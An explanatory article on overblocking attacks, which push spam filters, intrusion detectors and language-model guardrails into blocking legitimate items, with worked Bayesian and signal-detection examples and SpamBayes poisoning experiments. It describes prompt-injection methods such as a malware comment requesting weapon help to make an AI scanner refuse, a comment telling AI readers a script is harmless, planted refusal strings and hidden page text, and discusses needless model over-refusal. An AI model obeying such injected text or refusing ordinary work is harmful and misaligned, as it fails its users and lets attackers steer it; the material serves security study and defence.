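# Attacks that work by making AI systems too cautious

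## What these attacks are and how to tell them from others

In 2026 the security company ESET found a malicious script, part of an attack on a target in Ukraine, that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The attackers had put the request in a comment, which is text the computer ignores when it runs a program. According to ESET, the request was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code.

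An *overblocking attack* is an attack whose immediate aim is to make a protective system block or refuse something it should accept, causing false positives or needless refusals. Researchers have discussed these attacks since at least 2006, first on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which watch a network for break-ins, and later on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants.

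A refusal is only the immediate goal of these attacks. The people behind the Ukrainian script want a scanner to refuse to discuss weapons only as a way to get their malware to run, which they hope the refusal will allow.

### Two errors and a threshold

In security work, "positive" means "harmful", much as a positive medical test means disease. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) labels malicious items 1 and benign items 0. A false positive is a benign item that the system labels 1, and a false negative is a malicious item that it labels 0. When a system checks whether a photograph or document is real, a false positive is a genuine item that it treats as fake.

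Most systems compute a score and compare it with a *decision threshold*, the level of suspicion above which the system blocks an item. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that gives every message a score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, marks it "unsure" up to 0.9, and calls it spam above that. If the user lowers the upper threshold to 0.7, the filter catches more spam but also blocks every wanted message that scores between 0.7 and 0.9. An attacker who wants false positives can therefore either raise the scores of wanted messages or give the operator a reason to lower the threshold.

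An attacker can also benefit from getting wanted messages marked "unsure" rather than spam. Nelson and colleagues consider this nearly as bad as sending them to the spam folder, because a filter that is unsure about everything saves its user no time.

Language models can also *refuse*, that is, decline to do what someone asked. Refusals come from two places. Developers train the model itself to turn down dangerous requests, which goes by the name of safety alignment. Many also add a *guardrail*, a separate filter or model that checks what goes into or comes out of the system. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model whose whole job is to label conversations safe or unsafe. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, call both of these safeguards and write down what an attacker wants from them. Let f be the safeguard, with f = 1 for "unsafe". Let u be a user's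 text, t the template that an application wraps around it, and M a set of harmless user texts. In the ideal attack, for every u in M,

f(u + t) = 0 and f′(u + g(t)) = 1

Here the plus sign joins two pieces of text, g is the attacker's change to the template, and f′ is the safeguard after any tampering. An attacker who can only alter the template works on the system as it runs, while one who can retrain the safeguard changes f itself. In both cases the users' own words remain unchanged and harmless, so every output of 1 is a false positive.

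The Ukrainian script does not fit that formula neatly, because the file is malicious. A scanner that stopped at the comment would correctly treat the file as dangerous, but it would make the mistake of refusing the analyst's legitimate request to examine it. The definition therefore has to include needless refusals as well as false positives.

### Where they sit among attacks on learning systems

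*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the standard three-axis classification of attacks on systems that learn from data, and the 2010 paper refined it.

- Influence. A *causative* attack works through the training data, so it changes what the system learns. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the finished system already makes.
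- Security violation. An *integrity* attack gets harmful items in as false negatives. An *availability* attack denies people the use of the system or of what it guards, usually through false positives.
- Specificity. A *targeted* attack concerns one item or a few. An *indiscriminate* attack takes in a broad class. This axis, more than the others, is a sliding scale.

That makes eight classes. Familiar attacks, such as misspelling a word to get spam past a filter, are integrity attacks. Overblocking attacks belong to the four availability classes, each of which has an example.

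- Causative and targeted: a contractor sends a customer spam that contains the names of rival firms and their products. Once the customer's filter has trained on that spam, it blocks the rivals' bids. This is Nelson and colleagues' own illustration.
- Causative and indiscriminate: the spam contains a whole English dictionary, and the filter begins to block ordinary mail of every sort. Nelson and colleagues tested this one as well.
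- Exploratory and targeted: someone plants a document in the collection that a language model searches before it answers. The document ties a chosen question to some danger, so the model refuses that question, an attack that *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) sets out.
- Exploratory and indiscriminate: an attacker slips a short string into the template on a user's machine, and the guardrail rejects nearly everything the user sends. Zhang and colleagues built attacks of this type.

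Barreno and colleagues had little to put in the exploratory entries when they drew up their scheme. Their 2010 example was a flood of unwanted replies to someone's inbox, which depends little on the filter misjudging anything. Language models have made the run-time attack much easier because they take in their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. ESET describes the weakness as a lack of "dependable boundaries" between the two. Anyone who can get a sentence into the model's input can try to trigger a refusal without access to its training.

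Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns* that people now mostly call causative attacks *poisoning* and exploratory ones *evasion*. "Evasion" is an awkward name for attacks that aim to cause false positives, because the attacker wants to trigger detection, not avoid it. The meaning of "availability" has also shifted a little. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used it for an attack that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. "Overblocking" is a narrower term that covers only errors on the side of caution.

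The scheme also has a gap, because it sorts attacks by what they do to the classifier, and the attacker may have a further goal. The Ukrainian script tries to cause a refusal, which is an availability failure, in order to get malware onto a machine, which is an integrity failure. Classifying such a case requires asking what the attacker hopes to gain from the refusal.

### What the attacker gains, and by what means

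Sometimes the attacker wants genuine content to be blocked. Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who gets a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion, and the contractor with the poisoned spam has the same goal. Such an attacker needs the filter to stay on and the victim to notice nothing.

An attacker may instead want the scanner to refuse an item so that nobody examines it. Whether this works depends on the software around the model. A system that *fails open* lets an item through when a check gives no usable answer, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. The comment in the Ukrainian script helps the attacker only against a scanner that fails open, or against an analyst who moves on when the AI tool returns nothing. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) reports tests for the security group Cisco Talos in which the best of the texts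 that malware authors use to mislead AI analysis worked in about 35% of runs. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that a customer of a shared service could also set off refusals in their own sessions to avoid an automated compliance check.

An attacker may instead want the operator to turn the defence off. Barreno and colleagues raised this possibility in 2006, with the example of an intrusion detector that rejects so many legitimate connections that the administrator disables it. A spammer uses the dictionary attack for the same purpose, to make the victim give up on the filter so that all the spam arrives. This attacker wants the errors to be as noticeable as possible, while the contractor wants them to go unnoticed. A defender who catches the spammer by watching only for a surge of complaints will therefore miss the contractor.

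Attackers reach these ends by two mechanisms, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is a *trigger* in the item itself, like the comment in the script. Its effect is quick and mostly local, and it ends when somebody removes the trigger. But Frichette notes that an application that stores a conversation and replays it to the model will keep producing refusals until an operator clears the offending entry.

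The other mechanism is the *planted fake*, an item that an attacker makes and places so that genuine items resembling it come under suspicion. The contractor's messages are an example. They are spam, and the filter is right to block them, but the damage comes when it then gives a rival's name a higher spam score wherever the name appears. Nelson and colleagues restricted their simulated attacker to messages that the victim trains on as spam, so every label in the poisoned data was correct and a defender who checked the labels would find no errors.

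This difference affects whether an attacker can cause *category-level distrust*, the rejection of genuine items because of their kind, regardless of the evidence about each one. A trigger stops one item or one session, and the effect spreads to a category only if someone overreacts, say by banning every script that contains an odd comment. A planted fake is an attack on the category from the start. People are vulnerable to something similar. A person who falsely calls a genuine recording fake can benefit from fakes that others made, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

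### Neighbouring problems

A *jailbreak* tries to make the model answer a request that it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues describe jailbreaks as exploiting false negatives, whereas overblocking attacks exploit false positives. The two kinds of attack share many tools. To build an overblocking attack, Zhang and colleagues start from an openly harmful prompt and replace or delete parts of it until what remains is short and looks innocent but the safeguard still rejects it. One of their search methods comes directly from jailbreak research. Lowering the threshold for refusal makes jailbreaks harder but overblocking easier, because a smaller change is then enough to get a harmless request refused.

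*Prompt injection* is text hidden in material that a language model reads, meant to change how the model behaves. It is a delivery method and can serve either purpose. Fetterman describes an earlier piece of malware with a comment telling any AI reader that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. The comment sits in the same place as the weapons request, but it is meant to cause a false negative directly. It is therefore not an overblocking attack, even though both attackers ultimately want the same outcome.

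Accidental over-refusal produces the same errors without an attacker, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The distinction matters when developers measure their systems, because a test on ordinary requests shows how often those requests fail but gives little idea of what a person could achieve by searching for wording that triggers refusals. Zhang and colleagues treat robustness to false positives under attack as a separate property to evaluate. Accidental errors are still relevant because an exploratory attacker would start with them.

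Finally, an attacker can use text that keeps a guardrail reasoning at great length. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this attack, but it uses up computing time and works even if the guardrail's verdict is correct.

### Hard cases

Suppose several hundred accounts report a harmless video as abusive, and the platform's software hides any video once the reports pass a set number. This is an overblocking attack. The reports push the video over the threshold, even though the video itself contains no trigger. If the platform also trains a classifier on reported videos, the attack becomes causative, and similar videos may lose their audience too. If human moderators decide every case, the attackers have the same aim, but there is no automated decision to attack.

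A writer who plants a refusal trigger on their own page is harder to classify. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, published a test string that made Claude stop, so that developers could check how their software handles a refusal. Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of the blog. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025) hid text in the code of web pages, invisible to human visitors, that told language models to withhold the content or send the user to the site. Refining that text raised its success rate from 2.5% to 88.6%. They call the method a defence and treat the language model that takes the content as the attacker.

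Judged only by their immediate aim, both are overblocking, since the pages are harmless and the refusals are deliberate. But neither has a victim whose access the writer had no right to limit. The owner of a page may put it behind a password, and hiding it from AI readers is not obviously different. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes a clear attack, in which a stranger put the same string on clawtom's Wikipedia talk page and a scheduled AI agent then broke down every time it fetched the page. Aphyr's blog falls in between, because the string ended the reader's whole conversation with Claude instead of only withholding the page. By May 2026, according to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer worked.

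Defenders can also use this trick. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) describes stopping an AI-run cyberattack by bringing up a subject that the attacking system is not allowed to discuss. The model refuses for an irrelevant reason, but its task was harmful, so the refusal is not needless and the case falls outside the definition.

A true warning counts as one of these attacks if it is meant to cause a false positive. If a firm tells a customer out of spite that a rival's installer contains spyware, and it does, the customer makes no error by blocking it, so there is no overblocking, whatever the firm's motive. But the firm might instead warn, again truthfully, that criminals are circulating fake copies of the rival's installer, hoping that the customer will block the real one too. That warning counts even if blocking all copies is the customer's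 most sensible policy, which it may well be if the fakes are common and hard to tell from the original.

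## Why planted fakes can make it rational to reject genuine items

A customer who blocks every copy of an installer because too many copies in circulation are fake may be acting rationally. Whether they are depends on how likely a copy is to be fake, and on how much harm comes from installing a fake compared with blocking a genuine copy. An attacker can raise the likelihood of a fake just by adding more of them.

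### A worked example

Suppose a judge, who may be a person or a program, handles a category of 1,000 items. Of these, 950 are genuine and 50 are fake, and they all look alike. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item is fake (F) rather than genuine (G) once the judge has seen its features x:

P(F | x) = P(F) P(x | F) / [P(F) P(x | F) + P(G) P(x | G)]

P(F) is the *base rate*, the share of fakes in the category before the judge looks at any item. Because the fakes look like the genuine items, the features are equally likely on both and cancel out, so every item is 5% likely to be fake.

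What the judge should do about a 5% chance depends on the costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, the judge should block an item when its probability of being fake exceeds

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of blocking a genuine item and C_FN the cost of passing a fake. Let passing a fake cost 4 and blocking a genuine item cost 1. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, and the judge passes everything. That costs 200, against 950 for blocking everything.

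Suppose an attacker now adds fakes to the 50 already in the category. With 237 fakes in total, an item is 19.97% likely to be fake, and with 238 it is 20.03% likely, so 188 planted fakes are enough to push the chance above 20% and make the judge block all 950 genuine items. About four out of five blocked items are then genuine, but blocking them is still the right policy given the harm each kind of mistake does. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a bank should refuse a $20 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 34%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

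At the tipping point, blocking everything is only slightly better for the judge than passing everything, with a loss of 950 instead of 952. But the choice matters a great deal to the owners of the genuine items, because the judge blocks about five of their items for each planted fake.

The result changes if genuine and fake items differ in some feature. Suppose genuine items are ten times as likely as fakes to carry a credential, such as a signature that is hard to forge. The attacker adds 450 fakes to the existing 50, so there are 500 fakes to 950 genuine items. Among items with the credential, Bayes' rule divides those odds by ten, to 50 to 950. A credentialed item is only about 5% likely to be fake, the same as any item before the attack. With this ten-to-one difference, the attacker would have to plant 2,326 fakes to get credentialed items blocked.

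The credential doesn't protect genuine items that lack it. If 90% of genuine items and 9% of fakes carry it, the 95 genuine items without it are mixed with 455 fakes that also lack it, and the judge blocks them all. Genuine items must also remain ten times as likely as fakes to carry the credential during the attack. If the attacker gets it onto every planted fake, an item with the credential is about 35% likely to be fake, and the judge blocks those items too. Provenance credentials for photographs and video face both problems.

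### Ability and readiness

The judge in the example cannot tell the items apart, but most real judges can to some extent. *Signal detection theory* describes such a judge with two numbers, one for how well it separates fakes from genuine items and one for how readily it labels an item fake.

The theory supposes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of fakery. Fakes tend to give more of it than genuine items, but the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and calls everything above it fake. If H is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake and FA the share of genuine items that it calls fake, then in the simplest version

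d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The ability, d′, is the distance between the average fake and the average genuine item, measured in units of their spread. The readiness is c, and a lower c means a judge that says "fake" more easily.

Give the judge in the example a d′ of 2, which is fairly good. Its best criterion depends on the base rate and the costs. A formula by Tanner and Swets, which *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses for the same purpose, puts it at c = ln(β)/d′. Here β is the ratio of genuine items to fakes multiplied by C_FP/C_FN. The attack then looks like this:

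| | Before the attack | After 188 planted fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes the judge learns from | 50 | 238 |
| Best criterion, c | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Genuine items blocked, of 950 | 36 | 151 |
| Original fakes caught, of 50 | 29 | 42 |
| Ability, d′ | 2 | 2 |

Because the judge can distinguish fakes from genuine items to some extent, it now blocks 151 genuine items instead of 950. That is still four times as many as before the attack, even though the attacker did nothing to make fakes and genuine items harder to tell apart. If the planted fakes exist only in the sample the judge learned from, the attack also increases the judge's total losses by its own measure. Catching 13 more real fakes reduces those losses by about 51, but blocking the extra genuine items adds 115.

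A defender could easily miss this, because a test of whether the judge still ranks fakes above genuine items would show no change. Overall accuracy can also hide differences in how readily models act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models on deciding when to use a software tool. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

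There is some evidence that a language model's readiness to refuse is easier to change than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a lower c under the refusal prompts, while the effects on d′ were small and inconsistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.35, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. These were ordinary instructions, and an attacker who searched for the most effective wording might cause a larger shift.

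An attacker may not need to plant anything if it can tell the judge that fakes are common. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the 20% and 80% conditions. Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the models shifted by about half that or less. After it, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, though part of this may reflect a general tendency to give more extreme answers. Their ability to tell the texts apart changed little and in no consistent direction. If the judge in the first example reacted twice as strongly as it should to a rise in fakes, 59 planted fakes would be enough to make it reject genuine items, instead of 188.

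The split between ability and readiness is only approximate. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), raising a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, changed both. Making a model more suspicious also doesn't always do harm, since an attacker's first few fakes could help a judge that believes nearly everything. Dong and colleagues shifted several models' readiness to act, and accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant and fell in those that had been too ready.

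Psychologists use the same two numbers to ask whether warnings make people better at spotting false news or only readier to call news false.

### The base-rate problem in alarm systems

When fakes or attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about 100 to 1.

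Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are true, and Axelsson expects that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, it reduces the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%.

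The problem also affects AI systems that look for invented references in scientific papers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested a range of these systems and calculated how they would perform if 2% of references were fake. About one in every 6 to 10 references flagged by the best would be fake, compared with fewer than one in 35 of those flagged by the most aggressive.

One way an attacker can use the rarity of true alarms is to set off false ones until people ignore alarms altogether. In Axelsson's better case, there are about two true alarms a day and one false one, so adding a hundred false alarms a day would reduce the share of true ones to about 2%. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

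Planting fakes raises the share of blocked items that are fake, because the alarms about the planted items are correct. For the judge with a d′ of 2, that share rises from 45% before the attack to 57% afterwards. An operator who tracks only this percentage would conclude that the system had improved, even though it was blocking four times as many genuine items as before.

### The attack as an argument

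The reasoning behind an attack with planted fakes has four premises.

1. The planted fakes enter the sample from which the judge learns how common fakes are.
2. The judge cannot separate them from genuine items.
3. The judge applies what it learns to the whole category.
4. At the resulting probability of fakery, the judge's costs favour blocking.

If all four conditions hold, the judge blocks the genuine items even though its reasoning is sound. In practice, each condition can hold partly, so an attack may partly succeed.

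Planted fakes make a judge more suspicious only if they reach the sample it learns from. A judge that learned once and never updates will not become more suspicious, however many fakes the attacker plants later. But if those fakes are circulating, it will let them in, so the attack causes false negatives instead. With 450 planted fakes in the first example, passing everything costs 2,000, more than twice the cost of blocking everything.

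Fakes may also matter without being in any sample. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that the likelihood of fakes weakens genuine evidence even if no fakes exist. Suppose a politician's opponents were about to fake a damaging video and stopped only because a genuine one turned up. A viewer of the genuine video could easily have been fooled, though no fake was ever made. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* goes further, arguing that a single sophisticated deepfake may stop a viewer's true beliefs from counting as knowledge if the viewer could easily have come across it. A decision does not require such a strict standard. In the worked example, one extra fake raises the probability of fakery from 5.0% to 5.1%, which gives the judge no reason to do anything differently.

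**What if the judge knows that an attacker planted the fakes?** The answer depends on whether more of them will arrive. If the attacker put 188 fakes into the training data and nowhere else, new items are still only 5% likely to be fake. A judge that can identify the planted items should delete them. A judge that knows only how many there are can still correct its estimates with a theorem of Elkan's, which in terms of odds reads

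p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Here p is the estimate learned from a sample with base rate b, and p′ is the corrected estimate for a true base rate of b′. With b at 20.03% and b′ at 5%, the judge's estimate falls from 20.03% back to 5%, and the judge passes everything again.

The theorem assumes that only the base rate has changed, so the planted fakes must be a fair sample of fakes in general. An attacker can break that assumption by concentrating them. Suppose a judge handles ten categories like the one in the example and corrects only for the overall share of fakes. An attacker who puts every fake into one category can still get it blocked, but needs 358 fakes instead of the 188 needed without the correction.

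If the planted fakes are still circulating, knowing who planted them and why does not by itself change the chance that the next item is fake. This knowledge helps only if it leads the judge to a mark that the fakes share, or gives the judge reason to expect that they will stop.

Harris takes up the philosopher Don Fallis's comparison of fakes to harmless king snakes, some of which have the colouring of the venomous coral snake. The more mimics there are, the less the colouring reveals about whether a snake is dangerous. But a snake expert can tell the two apart, so the mimics don't mislead the expert. Similarly, Harris holds that fakes weaken genuine items only for an audience that finds the fakes convincing. A judge that spots the planted fakes should therefore exclude them when it estimates how many fakes remain among the items it cannot resolve.

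Fakes have to be separable from genuine items by the features the judge uses to decide. Labelling the contractor's spam correctly did not protect the customer from it, because the filter classified later mail by its words, including the rival's name.

Fakes of one kind need not cast doubt on everything in the same medium. Harris points out that most deepfakes are pornographic and give little reason to doubt a video of a politician giving a speech. A video of a politician using a slur is also more suspect than one of the same politician saying a platitude, since hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. Harris does not offer a rule for which fakes are relevant to which genuine items, and admits that one is hard to state.

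Some AI systems generalise too broadly even without an attacker. Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested flagged papers published after their training data ended, apparently because the papers were unfamiliar. One model, GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged 41% of real references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. The exact rates depend on the prompt's wording, but an attacker who wanted such models to flag recent work would have needed to do little more.

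Narrower categories limit the damage from each attack, but they also reduce the number of fakes an attacker needs. If the judge splits its 1,000 items into ten groups, each with 95 genuine items and 5 fakes, an attacker can get one group blocked by planting 19 fakes. That suits someone who wants to harm a single competitor.

**Do the losses favour blocking?** If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the attacker has to plant 901 fakes. If passing a fake is twenty times as bad as blocking a genuine item, the judge blocks the whole category even without an attack. The more weight a judge gives to missing a fake, the fewer fakes an attacker needs. A judge can be overcautious just because it ignores losses to other people. In the example, the judge loses 1 when it blocks a genuine item. If the item's owner also loses 1 and the judge counts that, the threshold rises to 33% and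 the attacker needs 426 fakes.

The judge may also have a choice besides passing and blocking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals when acting on every alarm would cost too much but ignoring alarms would make the system useless. In the worked example, suppose the judge can check whether an item is fake and get a certain answer. Before the attack, checking is worth at most 0.2 per item, because passing everything loses only that much. At the tipping point it is worth 0.8, its maximum. An attacker who plants just enough fakes to tip the judge therefore also gives it the strongest reason to check, but 1,188 items now need checking, and the judge may not have the time or staff to do it.

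## Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks wanted mail

A spam filter that learns from its user's mail uses past messages to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam, which is the judge's problem from the worked example repeated for every word. An attacker who sends spam full of ordinary words can therefore make the filter treat those words as signs of spam.

### Early doubts and a first test

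By 2004 most widely used spam filters included a part that learned in this way, usually called a Bayesian filter. Spammers had begun to pad their messages with innocent words, and the industry disagreed about whether this did any harm. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that the companies that called the padding effective sold other kinds of filter, while the people who dismissed it had built Bayesian ones.

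Graham-Cumming distinguished two types of poisoning. A type I attack adds innocent words to spam to lower its score and get it delivered. A type II attack teaches the filter that innocent words are signs of spam, to cause false positives. The same padded message can do both. If it reaches the inbox and the user reports it, the filter learns that its innocent words occur in spam.

Most of the early tests were of type I. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested type II on 2,412 wanted messages and 481 spam messages. They added 102 words to every spam message, chosen at random from the 1,000 most common English words. They then trained a simple Bayesian filter on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. The added words reduced the filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, from 84.7%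 to 67.1%. The precision of a second version of the filter, which discarded uninformative words, fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

Those percentages make the damage look smaller than it was. They imply that the first filter went from blocking about 87 wanted messages to about 235, and the second from about 28 to about 88. Both also caught all the spam, whereas before they had missed a few messages.

That improvement in catching spam is one reason Stern and colleagues did not expect the attack in practice. Padding makes a spammer's own messages easier to catch, and it would change people's filters only if all the most active spammers did it. Any one of them could then leave the words out and get more mail through than the others. Stern and colleagues compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. They also expected filters with a long record of clean mail to change slowly, and thought new filters were more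 at risk.

Poisoning can also make a filter less cautious. Graham-Cumming sent spam messages to a filter, each containing one made-up word. This diluted the evidence against the words that real spammers use. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly less likely to block wanted mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

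### How SpamBayes scores a message

Two years later Nelson and colleagues showed that a single attacker could do the damage with about a hundred messages. Their target, SpamBayes, was a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It breaks each message into words and other fragments, including parts of the header, and gives each word w a score:

P(w) = R_S / (R_S + R_H)

R_S is the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word, and R_H is the share of wanted messages that do. The score is near 1 if the word is much more common in spam and near 0 if it is much more common in wanted mail.

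This is Bayes' rule with the base rate of spam fixed at one half. An attacker therefore can't raise SpamBayes' spam scores for all mail just by sending more spam, whereas adding more fakes was enough to have that effect in the worked example. The planted messages have to change the scores the filter gives to particular words.

A word that has appeared in only one or two messages would get an extreme score, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

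f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score of a word the filter has never seen, and s is the weight given to x. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. If n words remain, it calculates

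A = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w)) and B = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A is high when the words look like spam and B is high when they look like wanted mail. The message's score is (1 + A − B)/2. As SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains, a message that looks very much like both ends up near 0.5, and the filter marks it "unsure".

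Suppose a user has trained the filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 wanted ones. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain a long list of words, and the filter learns them as spam. For a word that had appeared in 20 wanted messages and 2 spam messages, R_S rises to 103/5,101, or about 0.0202, while R_H stays at 20/5,000, or 0.004. The new score is

P(w) = 0.0202 / (0.0202 + 0.004) ≈ 0.83

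Words with a longer history move much less:

| Where the word had appeared | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wanted messages, 2 spam | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 500 wanted messages, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| No earlier message | 0.5 (ignored) | 0.995 |

The last row uses the smoothed score f(w), and smoothing changes the other figures by less than 0.02.

The first two words were equally good signs of wanted mail before the attack. Afterwards, the rarer one became a strong sign of spam because its 101 new appearances far outnumbered the 22 the filter had already recorded.

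Before the attack, a wanted message with ten words that count towards its score gets below 0.01, whether those words are of the rarer or the more common kind. After the attack, if all ten are of the more common kind, the message scores about 0.04 and still reaches the inbox. If three are of the rarer kind, it scores about 0.27 and the filter marks it "unsure". If eight are, it scores about 0.95 and goes to the spam folder.

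The user therefore mostly loses mail with unusual vocabulary. A note from a colleague about lunch will probably arrive, but a first enquiry from a new customer about an unfamiliar product may not. Mail from regular correspondents has some protection because the filter also learns from headers, which the attacker in these experiments could not freely write. New senders lack that protection. According to SpamBayes' account, the first commercial message from a company the user does business with is quite likely to come out as "unsure" even without an attack.

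### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues tested their attacks on a public collection of 92,189 messages, which combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. For the main experiment, they drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, then repeatedly trained SpamBayes on nine tenths of the sample and tested it on the rest.

Nelson and colleagues first worked out what an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should send. Raising one word's spam score does not change the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers the score of a message. The best attack message therefore contains every possible word. Such a message is impossible in practice, but when they simulated the attack, the filter soon blocked all wanted mail.

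They then tried two word lists that a real attacker could use. One was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of wanted messages. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in real mail.

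Some of the misclassified messages were only marked "unsure". The same researchers later counted these separately from messages marked as spam, in a test with smaller inboxes where attack messages again made up 1% of the training mail. After the attack with the Usenet list, the filter sent 24% of wanted mail to the spam folder and marked another 29% "unsure".

Measured in words, the attack is much larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 attack messages, or 2% of the inbox, contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail when built from the Usenet list, and 7 times as many when built from the dictionary. At 1%, the attacker therefore supplied roughly three quarters of all the words in the training mail. Each dictionary message was more than 300 times as long as the average message in the inbox.

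SpamBayes gives a very long message a great deal of influence because it counts how many messages contain each word, regardless of the messages' length. A message with 98,568 words changes the count for each of them by as much as a one-line message would.

In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008), one of Stern's co-authors, suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from each message. The attack would still be possible but would take more messages. With a limit of 5,000 words, an attacker would have to split the dictionary across 20 messages, and would need about 2,000 messages to make every word appear 101 times. Those would be about 17% of the training mail, which is much easier to notice than the 1% needed without a limit.

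A user who loses a third of their wanted mail may well stop using the filter, as the spammer hopes. A user who keeps it and searches the spam folder for lost messages will still see the spammer's advertisements.

### The focused attack

The contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid can send much shorter messages, containing only words likely to appear in the bid. To test this, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 wanted messages at random as targets. They gave SpamBayes a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half spam, and then added attack messages containing the words of the target that the attacker had guessed correctly.

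An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target emails to spam or "unsure". A well-informed attacker kept the target email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

The reported size of this attack contains a mistake. Nelson and colleagues say they used 300 attack messages, equal to 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is only 6% of the 5,000 original messages. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the attacker needed 800 messages to get these results.

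The researchers also report a smaller attack, for which their figures agree. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The result seems to depend heavily on the choice of targets. When the researchers later repeated the experiment using only targets with more than 100 words, and gave the attacker exactly half of each target's words, 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time. Longer messages may be easier to block because they contain more words for the attacker to taint.

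Partial guesses work because guessing a word raises its score far more than missing it lowers it. For example, a word that appears in 10 wanted messages and 1 spam message in the 5,000-message inbox has a score of 0.09. Its score rises to 0.96 if 300 attack messages contain it, but falls only to 0.08 if they don't, because the attack still increases the total number of spam messages.

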